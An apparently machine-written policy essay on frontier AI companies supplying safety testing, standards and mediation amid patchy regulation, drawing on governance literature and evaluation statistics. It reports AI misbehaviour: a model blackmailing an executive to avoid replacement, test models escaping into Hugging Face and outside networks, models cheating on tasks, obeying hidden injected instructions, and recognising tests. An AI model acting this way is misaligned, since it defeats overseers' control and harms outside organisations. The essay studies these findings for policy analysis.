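# Private AI developers as suppliers of safety evaluations, technical standards and mediation where public regulation is absent

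## What the companies supply and what it means for public regulation to be absent

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do some work that people usually expect of public institutions. They test AI systems for danger, write technical specifications that other companies follow, and supply software and staff to help people in disputes reach agreement. In medicine or aviation, a public authority backs the testing and technical rules, and courts back the settlement of disputes. For AI, that backing is recent and patchy, and many countries have none.

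In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not ruled out that the model could help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. No law then required Anthropic to run those tests or act on the results. Anthropic was following its own policy, and Gallagher describes similar self-written frameworks at OpenAI, Google and xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

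Anthropic also wrote the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to outside data and software, and published it in November 2024. Its direct competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the protocol within months. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

The example of mediation comes from an experiment that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Their system, the Habermas Machine, was named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on divisive questions of British policy. The system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's agreement, then revised it after the members had criticised it in writing. The participants had signed up for a study and had little to lose if they failed to agree, unlike the parties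 to a lawsuit or a war.

### How far each service is a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use does not reduce the amount available to others and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. A flood warning on the radio meets both conditions.

The results of a safety evaluation become a public good once the developer publishes them, because a competitor, a journalist or a health ministry with no laboratory of its own can all use them without leaving less for others. Results kept inside the company are not a public good, since outsiders have no access to them. Many evaluations are only partly public, sometimes by law. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Its summaries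 of the risks from using models inside the company go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public-records law. The developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of that secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would also help people who want to cause harm.

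A confidential test can still benefit the public. If a developer finds that its model gives usable advice on growing a pathogen and then blocks that advice, everyone who might have caught the disease is better off, including people who have never heard of the company. The lower risk is a public good even though the test result is not, but outsiders have to trust the developer that the risk is lower.

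A technical standard is a public good if anyone may read it and build on it for free, as with the Model Context Protocol, and it becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Economists call a standard a club good if non-payers can be shut out, either by a standards body that sells its documents or by a company with a patent on something the standard requires.

Of the three services, mediation is the least like a public good, because the mediator can turn disputants away, the disputants can keep their terms secret, and most of the benefit goes to them. Other people benefit when mediation prevents a strike that would have closed a port, saves court time that taxpayers would have funded, or averts fighting that would have driven neighbours from their homes. This benefit grows with the size of the dispute, from almost nothing for a disputed refund to a great deal for a civil war.

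Companies often supply mixtures of this kind. From 2000, the carmaker Daimler ran a large HIV/AIDS programme in South Africa for its workers, their families and the surrounding communities. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) uses the programme as an example of a company taking on a function of the state. Daimler could have refused to treat any given patient, but it could not have limited the benefit of fewer infections to the people it treated.

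### Four ways for regulation to be absent

Public regulation is absent where no binding rule exists, or where one exists but no public body can or will apply it. This covers at least four situations, and a company's offer to step in means something different in each.

Public regulation is most plainly absent where the legislature has passed no law. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. On the panel Keith covered, a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade association and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about how much of the job belongs to Congress and how much to the states.

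A law can also be in force without being effectively enforced. The European Union's AI Act put duties on providers of new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the European Commission unit in charge of those duties, had no enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For that year the Office could only collect information and talk to companies. New York City has had a law on automated hiring tools in force since July 2023, and had the powers to enforce it. But Braidwood (2026), the chief executive of a vendor called GLACIS, cites a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75 per cent of calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline had gone to the wrong place.

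Governments sometimes fill this kind of gap by handing the work to the company. When Europe created a "right to be forgotten" in search results, it left the search engines to judge the claims. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) reports that Google estimated in 2016 that its internal panels were deciding close to 600 claims a day, and attributes the arrangement to governments' shortage of money and technical skill.

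Krasner and Risse use the term "limited statehood" for the wider condition in which central authorities cannot implement and enforce rules, or lack a legitimate monopoly on the means of violence. The weakness may be confined to part of a country's territory, as in the Amazon region of Brazil or the north-east of Kenya, or to one field of policy, as with the environmental and schooling laws that many developing countries pass and never implement. Limited statehood comes in degrees, and by Krasner and Risse's count the vast majority of states, including Italy, have some of it.

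Because the concept concerns ability, it describes a country with working courts and police whose ministries employ nobody able to test a frontier model. It does not describe the United States, where Congress could pass an AI law and the state could enforce it. Rich countries may be closer to lacking this ability than their general competence suggests. Clark and Hadfield compare the roughly $6 billion that the US National Science Foundation spent in total in 2017 with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development alone. Those figures are old, and research budgets are only a rough guide to who can test frontier models.

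Krasner and Risse distinguish statehood from the services people receive because, once fully consolidated states are excluded, the relationship between how much statehood a country has and how well services reach its people is surprisingly weak. So when a state cannot regulate a technology, its citizens may still get tests and standards from someone else.

Some laws apply only within one jurisdiction. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Anyone in the world will be able to read the documents it makes companies publish, but confidential incident reports will go to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and a health ministry in another country has no right to see them. The EU's AI Act is tied to the EU market.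 In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and lawyers disputed whether the Act covered a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act leaves a test that goes to plan, on a model not yet on the market, to the developer.

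Finally, a law may be stopped before or after it is enacted. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. Colorado enacted an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the US Justice Department had brought. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A presidential order of December 2025 had also set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. This pressure has limits, because an order is not a statute and the Senate voted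 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts that vote among the industry's defeats.

### The binding rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 has survived all this, and two more states have followed with laws that are not yet in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day but delays its two heaviest duties, the safety framework and the independent audit, until 2028.

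| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties of frontier developers | Highest fine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for models with systemic risk also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini |
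| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | AGORA; Gallagher for the fine |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Public safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | $1 million, then $3 million | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Illinois General Assembly |
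| US federal law | No general statute; the FRONTIER Act is a bill | None | None | Keith; Broadband Breakfast |

The state laws are narrow. All three require a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and they define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. (Some summaries, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), give New York's threshold as 100 people, but the threshold in the final text is 50.) None requires a government test before release. The developer tests its own model against thresholds it sets itself, and the law requires it to publish a summary and keep its commitments.

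Europe's regulator can demand access to a model, evaluate it and, in serious cases, ask the provider to withdraw it from the market. It began using its powers in late August 2026 with its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that the result will depend on whether member states give those authorities enough resources.

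These rules barely cover mediation. The state laws do not mention it. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps apply the law to the facts of a case in alternative dispute resolution, but the duties for that list do not start until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For now, an AI mediator in Europe must tell people that it is an AI, and little else in the Act is specific to mediation.

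### Who does what

Four actors matter besides the developer. An outside evaluator tests a model it did not build, or examines the company that built it. A standards body writes and updates specifications; the best known is the International Organization for Standardization. A mediator, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, helps disputants work towards a deal they are free to refuse. The regulator is a public body with legal power to make demands and impose penalties, such as the AI Office in Brussels. Clark and Hadfield, both affiliated with OpenAI at the time, wanted to add a private regulator, a government-supervised firm from which AI companies would have to buy oversight. Laws on independent verification organisations use a related idea.

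One company can fill several of these roles at once. Anthropic built Claude Opus 4, tested it and wrote the protocol that connects it to other software. It therefore matters whether a developer performs a function itself or pays somebody else to. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent, and said that the limit did not apply to a model meant for writing code. xAI thus both set the limit and decided how to interpret it. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, monitors AI companies for this kind of conduct and is hardly neutral, but its view of xAI does not change the order of events.

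A developer that hires an outsider gives up part of that control but still chooses whom to hire. Under the Illinois law, the developer will select and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings.

Clothing retailers faced a version of this choice after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013. Gap and other American retailers formed an alliance that wrote safety standards for its members' supply contracts and set up a facility to inspect the factories. H&M and other European retailers signed a more binding accord, as Clark and Hadfield describe. They promised money for safety programmes and agreed that if anyone accused them of falling short, an outside arbitrator's decision would bind both sides. Union representatives sit on the accord's governing board, and an official of the International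 Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, chairs it.

An evaluator can also receive money without having a contract with the company it examines. New York's governor has opened a centre at Binghamton University, a public university in the state system, that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's new regulator review the companies' frameworks. The centre is public but partly funded by gifts, with $55 million in donations and capital behind it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

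## When companies supply public goods without being made to

Anthropic chose to pay for the tests of Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards that followed, while nearly everyone who benefited from the lower risk of biological attack paid nothing. Economists expect such public goods to be scarce because the supplier bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit. Each developer does better by free-riding, which means letting a competitor pay instead.

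The political scientist Tanja Börzel (2010) adds in *Governance with/out Government* that a company can break its promise to contribute when keeping it becomes expensive, and that trade associations rarely have penalties strong enough to prevent this. Companies that help write a rule also have a reason to make it weak if they will bear its cost.

### The threat of regulation and its substitutes

Companies supply some public goods by voluntary agreement, especially in countries with strong governments. Political scientists attribute much of this to the "shadow of hierarchy", a credible threat that the state will impose rules if private actors do not act. A company that expects a law may adopt its own rule in the hope of facing milder requirements. The company also has a reason to follow that rule for as long as the threat lasts.

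Governments have the opposite incentive. A government that can easily legislate has little need to bargain with companies. One that cannot legislate needs their help, but may refuse it because the companies have more money and expertise than its officials and could bend its judgement towards their interests, which is known as capture. Börzel therefore expects voluntary arrangements to work best when the threat of legislation is moderate. This puts weak states at a disadvantage, because they most need private help and are least able to threaten legislation.

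Börzel and Risse (2010) argued in *Governance without a state* that other pressures can substitute for the missing threat of regulation, and Börzel's paper of the same year describes several. The government of a company's home country can hold it to certain standards wherever it operates. Customers can stop buying a brand after a campaign against it. Investors can sell their shares or criticise the managers, even if the company sells nothing to the public. Local communities can put pressure on a company that ignores their norms, especially with help from campaigners abroad, as people in the Niger Delta did to Shell over pollution and human rights. According to *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (Börzel 2012), Shell then embraced corporate social responsibility, although observers still disputed how far it kept to those norms in the delta.

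The lack of a government can itself push companies to supply public goods. A company that needs healthy workers or safe roads, and does not expect the state to provide them, may pay for them itself. Börzel calls this pressure the "shadow of anarchy".

### A condition for voluntary supply

A simple condition brings these pressures together. A firm supplies a public good if

b + pR > c

where b is the firm's own benefit from supplying the good, p is the chance that the state will otherwise impose regulation, R is the cost of that regulation, which the firm averts by supplying, and c is the cost of supplying.

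Suppose that b = 6, c = 10 and R = 20, all in millions of dollars. If p is 0.3, then b + pR = 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 12, which is more than c, so the firm supplies the public good. If an election then lowers p to 0.1, b + pR falls to 8 and the firm stops, although neither the danger to the public nor the cost of dealing with it has changed. The turning point is p = (c − b)/R, which here is 0.2.

Where the state cannot regulate at all, p is zero and the firm supplies only if b is greater than c. Customers, investors and neighbours can raise b above c, and so can the firm's own need for the good. A foreign government adds a second threat, with its own p and R.

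The condition assumes that the firm's conduct alone decides whether a law is passed, but legislators usually respond to a whole industry. If one firm's good behaviour lowers the chance of a law only from 0.3 to 0.27, the firm gains 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. The left-hand side is then 6.6, and the firm leaves the work to its competitors. The condition also omits lobbying, which the firm might choose instead if it lowers p for less money.

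The condition also doesn't cover the quality of what the firm supplies or who gets it. A firm can offer a low-quality version, limit the benefit to its own staff, or choose a standard that its rivals cannot meet. Firms cannot supply some goods without a working state alongside them, and some states obstruct them. The condition also treats motives only as calculation. Börzel thinks that companies keep their commitments in the long run only if their managers come to accept the norms behind them.

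### Carmakers and mines in South Africa

In *Does it Really Take the State?*, Börzel, Hönke and Thauer (2012) looked for these pressures in South Africa, where environmental law is strict but local agencies often cannot enforce it. In a four-year project, researchers interviewed managers, trade unionists, officials and campaigners about the car and mining industries, mostly in 2007 and 2008.

To isolate the effect of reputation, one study compared three carmakers that were alike in most respects, but two sold to the premium market and one to the mass market. All three ran environmental management systems that met the international standard ISO 14001 and required their direct suppliers to do the same. The two premium makers also had in-house rules that matched or exceeded European law, while the mass producer's own rules were mostly about quality. A valuable brand seems to have raised standards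 that were already high, but three companies are too few to rule out other causes.

Carmakers in South Africa had their own reason to fight HIV, because they stood to lose workers they had spent heavily to train. About 18 per cent of the country's adults had the virus in 2007, and the government had lacked both the ability and the will to fight it comprehensively. BMW, Toyota, Volkswagen and others set up workplace programmes, then joined local schools, clinics and hospitals in projects to promote prevention and train nurses and doctors.

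The mining companies took longer to reach the same point. They recognised the epidemic as a business risk in the 1980s and at first responded by excluding infected employees. They changed course under pressure from trade unions and the post-apartheid government, which banned compulsory testing and automatic dismissal. Their later programmes were less voluntary than they look, because a binding labour law had already made the old policy illegal and sick workers more expensive to neglect.

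Public shaming worked on some companies and failed with others. Human-rights campaigners accused the gold producer AngloGold Ashanti of complicity with a rebel group in eastern Congo, and by 2010 it ranked second in the Johannesburg Stock Exchange's index of social responsibility. Gold Fields, which had faced no such campaign, did less. In Cape Town, neighbours of a chemical company that made fibre for tyres campaigned against its pollution in the 1990s, but achieved little because the company sold nothing to consumers. They then turned to members of parliament and the city. Officials left the negotiations to the campaigners but let the company know it could face new rules or an unfriendly business climate. The company gradually cut its pollution, and later sponsored the negotiating forum, hoping to draw in its competitors. In the terms of the condition, the neighbours had failed to raise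 b with their first campaign but raised p by turning to officials.

In several of the South African cases, much depended on factors outside the condition. In Durban, companies, the city and an international health fund prepared a programme of HIV prevention and treatment but withdrew when the national government demanded full control. In East London, a carmaker offered places on its HIV programme to poor people from nearby townships, but the health department wanted the places for its own employees. A German carmaker in the same city almost failed its ISO 14001 certification because no authority had set local limits on its emissions and waste.

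Self-interest also shaped the standards that companies supported. The diamond company De Beers joined the Kimberley certification scheme, set up in 2003 to keep diamonds from war zones off the market, after a campaign against "blood diamonds". It was losing market share to smaller traders and expected the scheme to keep new competitors out. South Africa's carmakers successfully lobbied for stricter emission rules to keep out cheap Chinese and Indian cars. The rules may have made the air cleaner, but people in remote townships lost the chance to buy a cheap car to get to work.

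Most of this evidence is descriptions of the companies' policies, certificates and programmes by people close to them. It is good evidence that the companies acted, but much weaker evidence of how much illness or pollution they prevented.

### Most supply where the need is least

In the handbook chapter *Business*, Börzel and Deitelhoff (2018) draw a dilemma from research on companies that supply public goods voluntarily. Companies are most likely to supply collective goods beyond their own operations where they are least needed to make up for a missing state.

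The substitutes for state pressure depend on a strong state somewhere else. Börzel argues in her 2012 paper that a home government can hold a company to account abroad only if it can enforce its own laws, and that the customers who punish a brand mostly live in well-regulated countries. Krasner and Risse expect outsiders to succeed most often with simple tasks, such as immunising people against smallpox, which one organisation can do in a single intervention. Treating HIV, by contrast, takes years and needs clinics that will still be there if the company leaves. Companies are also readier to reduce the harm they do themselves than to provide a service, which usually costs far more. Börzel found heavy spending on services such as health care only where companies needed them for their own business.

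Börzel and Deitelhoff acknowledge as a weakness that most of this literature concerns multinationals with head offices in consolidated democracies. Such firms face foreign regulators, brand-conscious customers and critical shareholders, so their conduct is a poor guide to how firms without these pressures behave. A local company might do less because nobody abroad is watching, or more because its owners live among the people affected.

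The South African mines provide a partial check, since most of the companies began in South Africa. However, the most active ones had shares trading in London, New York or Toronto, and Anglo American had moved its head office to Britain. Many smaller and less visible mining firms did little or nothing. This suggests that exposure to foreign investors and campaigners matters more than nationality, but the exposed companies were also the big ones, and Börzel and colleagues could not separate the effects of exposure and size. Azizi, Börzel and Hansen, in *Governance and Business-Society Relations in Areas of Limited Statehood*, have since extended the inquiry to international NGOs and indigenous authorities, neither of which has to make a profit. The objection therefore limits how far the finding reaches, but it does not undermine the finding for large multinationals, which include the frontier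 developers that most countries deal with.

### The White House commitments of 2023

AI developers faced a mild shadow of hierarchy in July 2023, when seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish the models' abilities and limits. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so everyone involved had reason to think regulation might follow.

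Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

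The scores measure public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit, though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another.) Developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and good reasons not to describe how, so a low score may be poor evidence of what they do. The need for secrecy does not explain low scores on bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer to outsiders who report faults, because a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Eight companies still scored zero on that commitment.

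The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first group of signatories also scored much higher than the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect what these companies would have done without a promise to the White House. The study cannot test this because it has no earlier scores.

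### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the period up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Average grades run from 0 to 4.3, as in American universities, and no company got more than a C+.

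| Developer | Home | Overall score | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, US-owned | 2.01 | B- | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D | F | F |
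| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | D- | F | F |

The experts relied mainly on what companies disclose and could weight the indicators as they liked. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company's grade depends partly on whether it supports that policy. The index is more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

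Being based in a rich democracy does not guarantee a good grade, since xAI and Mistral both failed. Mistral pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write a safety framework, and two years later it had not published one. It came last even though the EU's AI Act already applied to it. However, the AI Office had no power to fine anyone until two months after the index's evidence ended, so the result is weaker evidence against regulation than it looks. Mistral's models are also less capable than the leaders', so it has less to test for. The institute attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment and not to their own initiative.

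### Whether developers deliver most where safety sells

If b matters as much as the condition implies, developers should do best at the kinds of safety that customers will pay for. The White House scores fit this fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues see a clear market incentive to do, while only about a third reported safety evaluations. The 2026 index also gave companies their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, the preparation for AI systems that could escape human control. Customers can use a published description of how a model is meant to behave, but hardly any choose a chatbot based on its maker's plans for existential safety.

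More direct evidence comes from a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched to compare models, as covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Customers lose money when a model cheats on its task or obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of tests, and attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in only 2.3 per cent. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, however, which mainly protect people who are not customers, weakened under sustained pressure.

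The same tracker's results are also evidence against a simple market explanation. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash more than 60 per cent of the time, although both companies want customers as much as OpenAI does. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing such figures will start a "race to the top". If he is right, buyers have so far lacked the information to reward the safer models.

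It is also hard to treat any of these results as proof that developers adopt safety measures because they help sales, since the measures that sell also tend to be cheap. Publishing a model's abilities costs a developer very little, while a developer that halts work on a dangerous model could lose its place in the market. A high b and a low c predict the same behaviour, and none of these studies measures either.

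### What developers have done since

Companies have weakened their most demanding promises first. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in some form to pause on their own if their models came too close to dangerous limits. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped that promise, in some cases making it depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's revised policy, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing in light of competitors' conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that all can verify. This is a clear case of the free-rider problem, because a company that stopped alone would bear the full burden of stopping and the danger would remain.

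Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies were backing away from these pledges before governments had put a durable alternative in place. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, also fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall is due to new criteria and to the addition of secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tended to score slightly higher, though this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

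By contrast, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although the index's reviewers still found few measurable thresholds in them and little independent auditing. California had required large developers to publish such a framework since January 2026, so by then the documents were no longer purely voluntary, though no law required a company to pause.

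## Safety evaluation: how it is done and what it can show

Developers' safety frameworks commit them to testing new models for certain dangers and acting on the results. The value of that commitment depends on the tests, which are harder to design and interpret than they appear from a single score.

### From a feared harm to a decision about release

A developer that tests a model for a danger, such as the biological-weapons risk that Anthropic worried about with Claude Opus 4, has to use judgement in choosing the harm, finding a task that stands in for it, setting a threshold, running the test, interpreting the result and deciding whether to release the model.

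Companies can only test for harms that somebody has thought of. A developer testing for biological weapons risk cannot ask volunteers to grow a pathogen, so it might ask them to write a plan for growing one and have specialists grade the plans. Writing a plan doesn't require the laboratory skill that a real attacker would need, so the test may overstate the danger. It may also understate the danger if the specialists deduct marks for missing details that an attacker could do without.

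Suppose ten volunteers write their plans with only a search engine and ten others also use the model. The developer switches off the model's safeguards to measure how much the model could help someone who got round them. The developer decides in advance that a gain of 30 marks out of 100 would call for stricter protection. The first group averages 30 marks and the second 55. The gain is 25, so the model passes.

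With such small groups, luck could explain much of the result. If the standard deviation of the marks in each group is 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 6 to 44 marks, so the model may hardly help or may be well over the threshold. To cut the margin of error to 5 marks, the developer would need more than 120 volunteers in each group.

The developer therefore has to choose between releasing a model that passed on average and holding it back until it can rule out a gain of 30. Anthropic took the more cautious course with Claude Opus 4. No experiment can settle whether 30 is the right limit, because that depends on a judgement about how much help is too much.

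Small choices in a test's design can also change the score. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. Results can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and even on the order of the possible answers. A test also has to measure the behaviour that matters, which researchers call construct validity. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to direct a person in crisis to help. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts design tests together, and that developers compare any AI system's marking with that of human experts.

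### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A test that finds a danger proves that the danger exists, at least under the conditions of the test, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the danger is absent. A model that misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of showing no misbehaviour in 100 runs. A developer that sees no misbehaviour in 100 runs therefore cannot confidently exclude a rate of nearly 3 per cent, which would mean a great many incidents in a product with millions of users.

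How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often a dangerous model would pass. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that half of dangerous models pass the test, and that 95 per cent of harmless ones do. The chance that a model which has passed is dangerous is then

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 5.5 per cent.

The test has only cut the risk that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent. If one in twenty dangerous models passed, the risk would fall to 0.6 per cent. Developers seldom know what share of dangerous models would pass, because they have few known dangerous models to try the test on.

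A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In one experiment, researchers gave models from several developers access to email at fictional companies, where the models found threats to replace them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one version, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure does not predict everyday behaviour. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models, after changes to their training, never attempted blackmail in the original test. It also warned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the result. It is therefore unclear whether the later models behave better in general or only in this scenario.

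Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, lists the same problem as a limitation. Models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Some tests have also become too easy to be informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now score near the top of the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research, so those tests can no longer show that the models lack the ability.

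Even a search for harm that has already happened can miss cases. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet, and found three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, although it also relied on a Claude model to judge what Claude models had done.

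### Four arrangements for testing

Who runs a test, and how much they can see, determines which of these problems they can overcome.

| Arrangement | What the testers can use | What they can reveal | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Everything the company has, including unfinished models and training records | Dangers at any stage of development | Problems that the staff share a blind spot for, or that the company keeps quiet about |
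| Developers testing each other | A competitor's released models, through an interface | Bad behaviour that the competitor's own tests overlooked | Unreleased models and the competitor's internal safeguards |
| Outside tests through an interface | A model, sometimes before release or without its safeguards | What the model can do and how it behaves in the evaluator's own tests | How the company uses, restricts and monitors the model |
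| Embedded assessments | Internal systems, staff and documents within an agreed scope | Weak monitoring, excessive permissions and the causes of incidents | Anything outside the scope, or that the company's records leave out |

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the second arrangement in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

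A competitor has the expertise to run difficult tests and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But it also has a reason to be lenient, since the company it is testing will test its models in return. Both companies tested models that the public was already using, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release.

Independent evaluators can test models before release. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Evaluators usually work through the same kind of interface as paying customers, though some have received models without safeguards or for internal use only. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this access cannot show whether a developer's own safeguards work. A developer could build a copy of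 its internal systems for outsiders to test, but they would find it hard to check the copy's accuracy, and the original systems change all the time.

An embedded assessment avoids this problem by having evaluators work inside the company. They can question the engineers who built a safeguard, ask for more data when an answer puzzles them, and check the company's statements against what they observe. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. Embedded assessment can also be safer for the company than remote access, because evaluators can use the company's devices on its premises and the company need not send sensitive credentials over the internet.

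Evaluators with inside access still need to trust the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of the time at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

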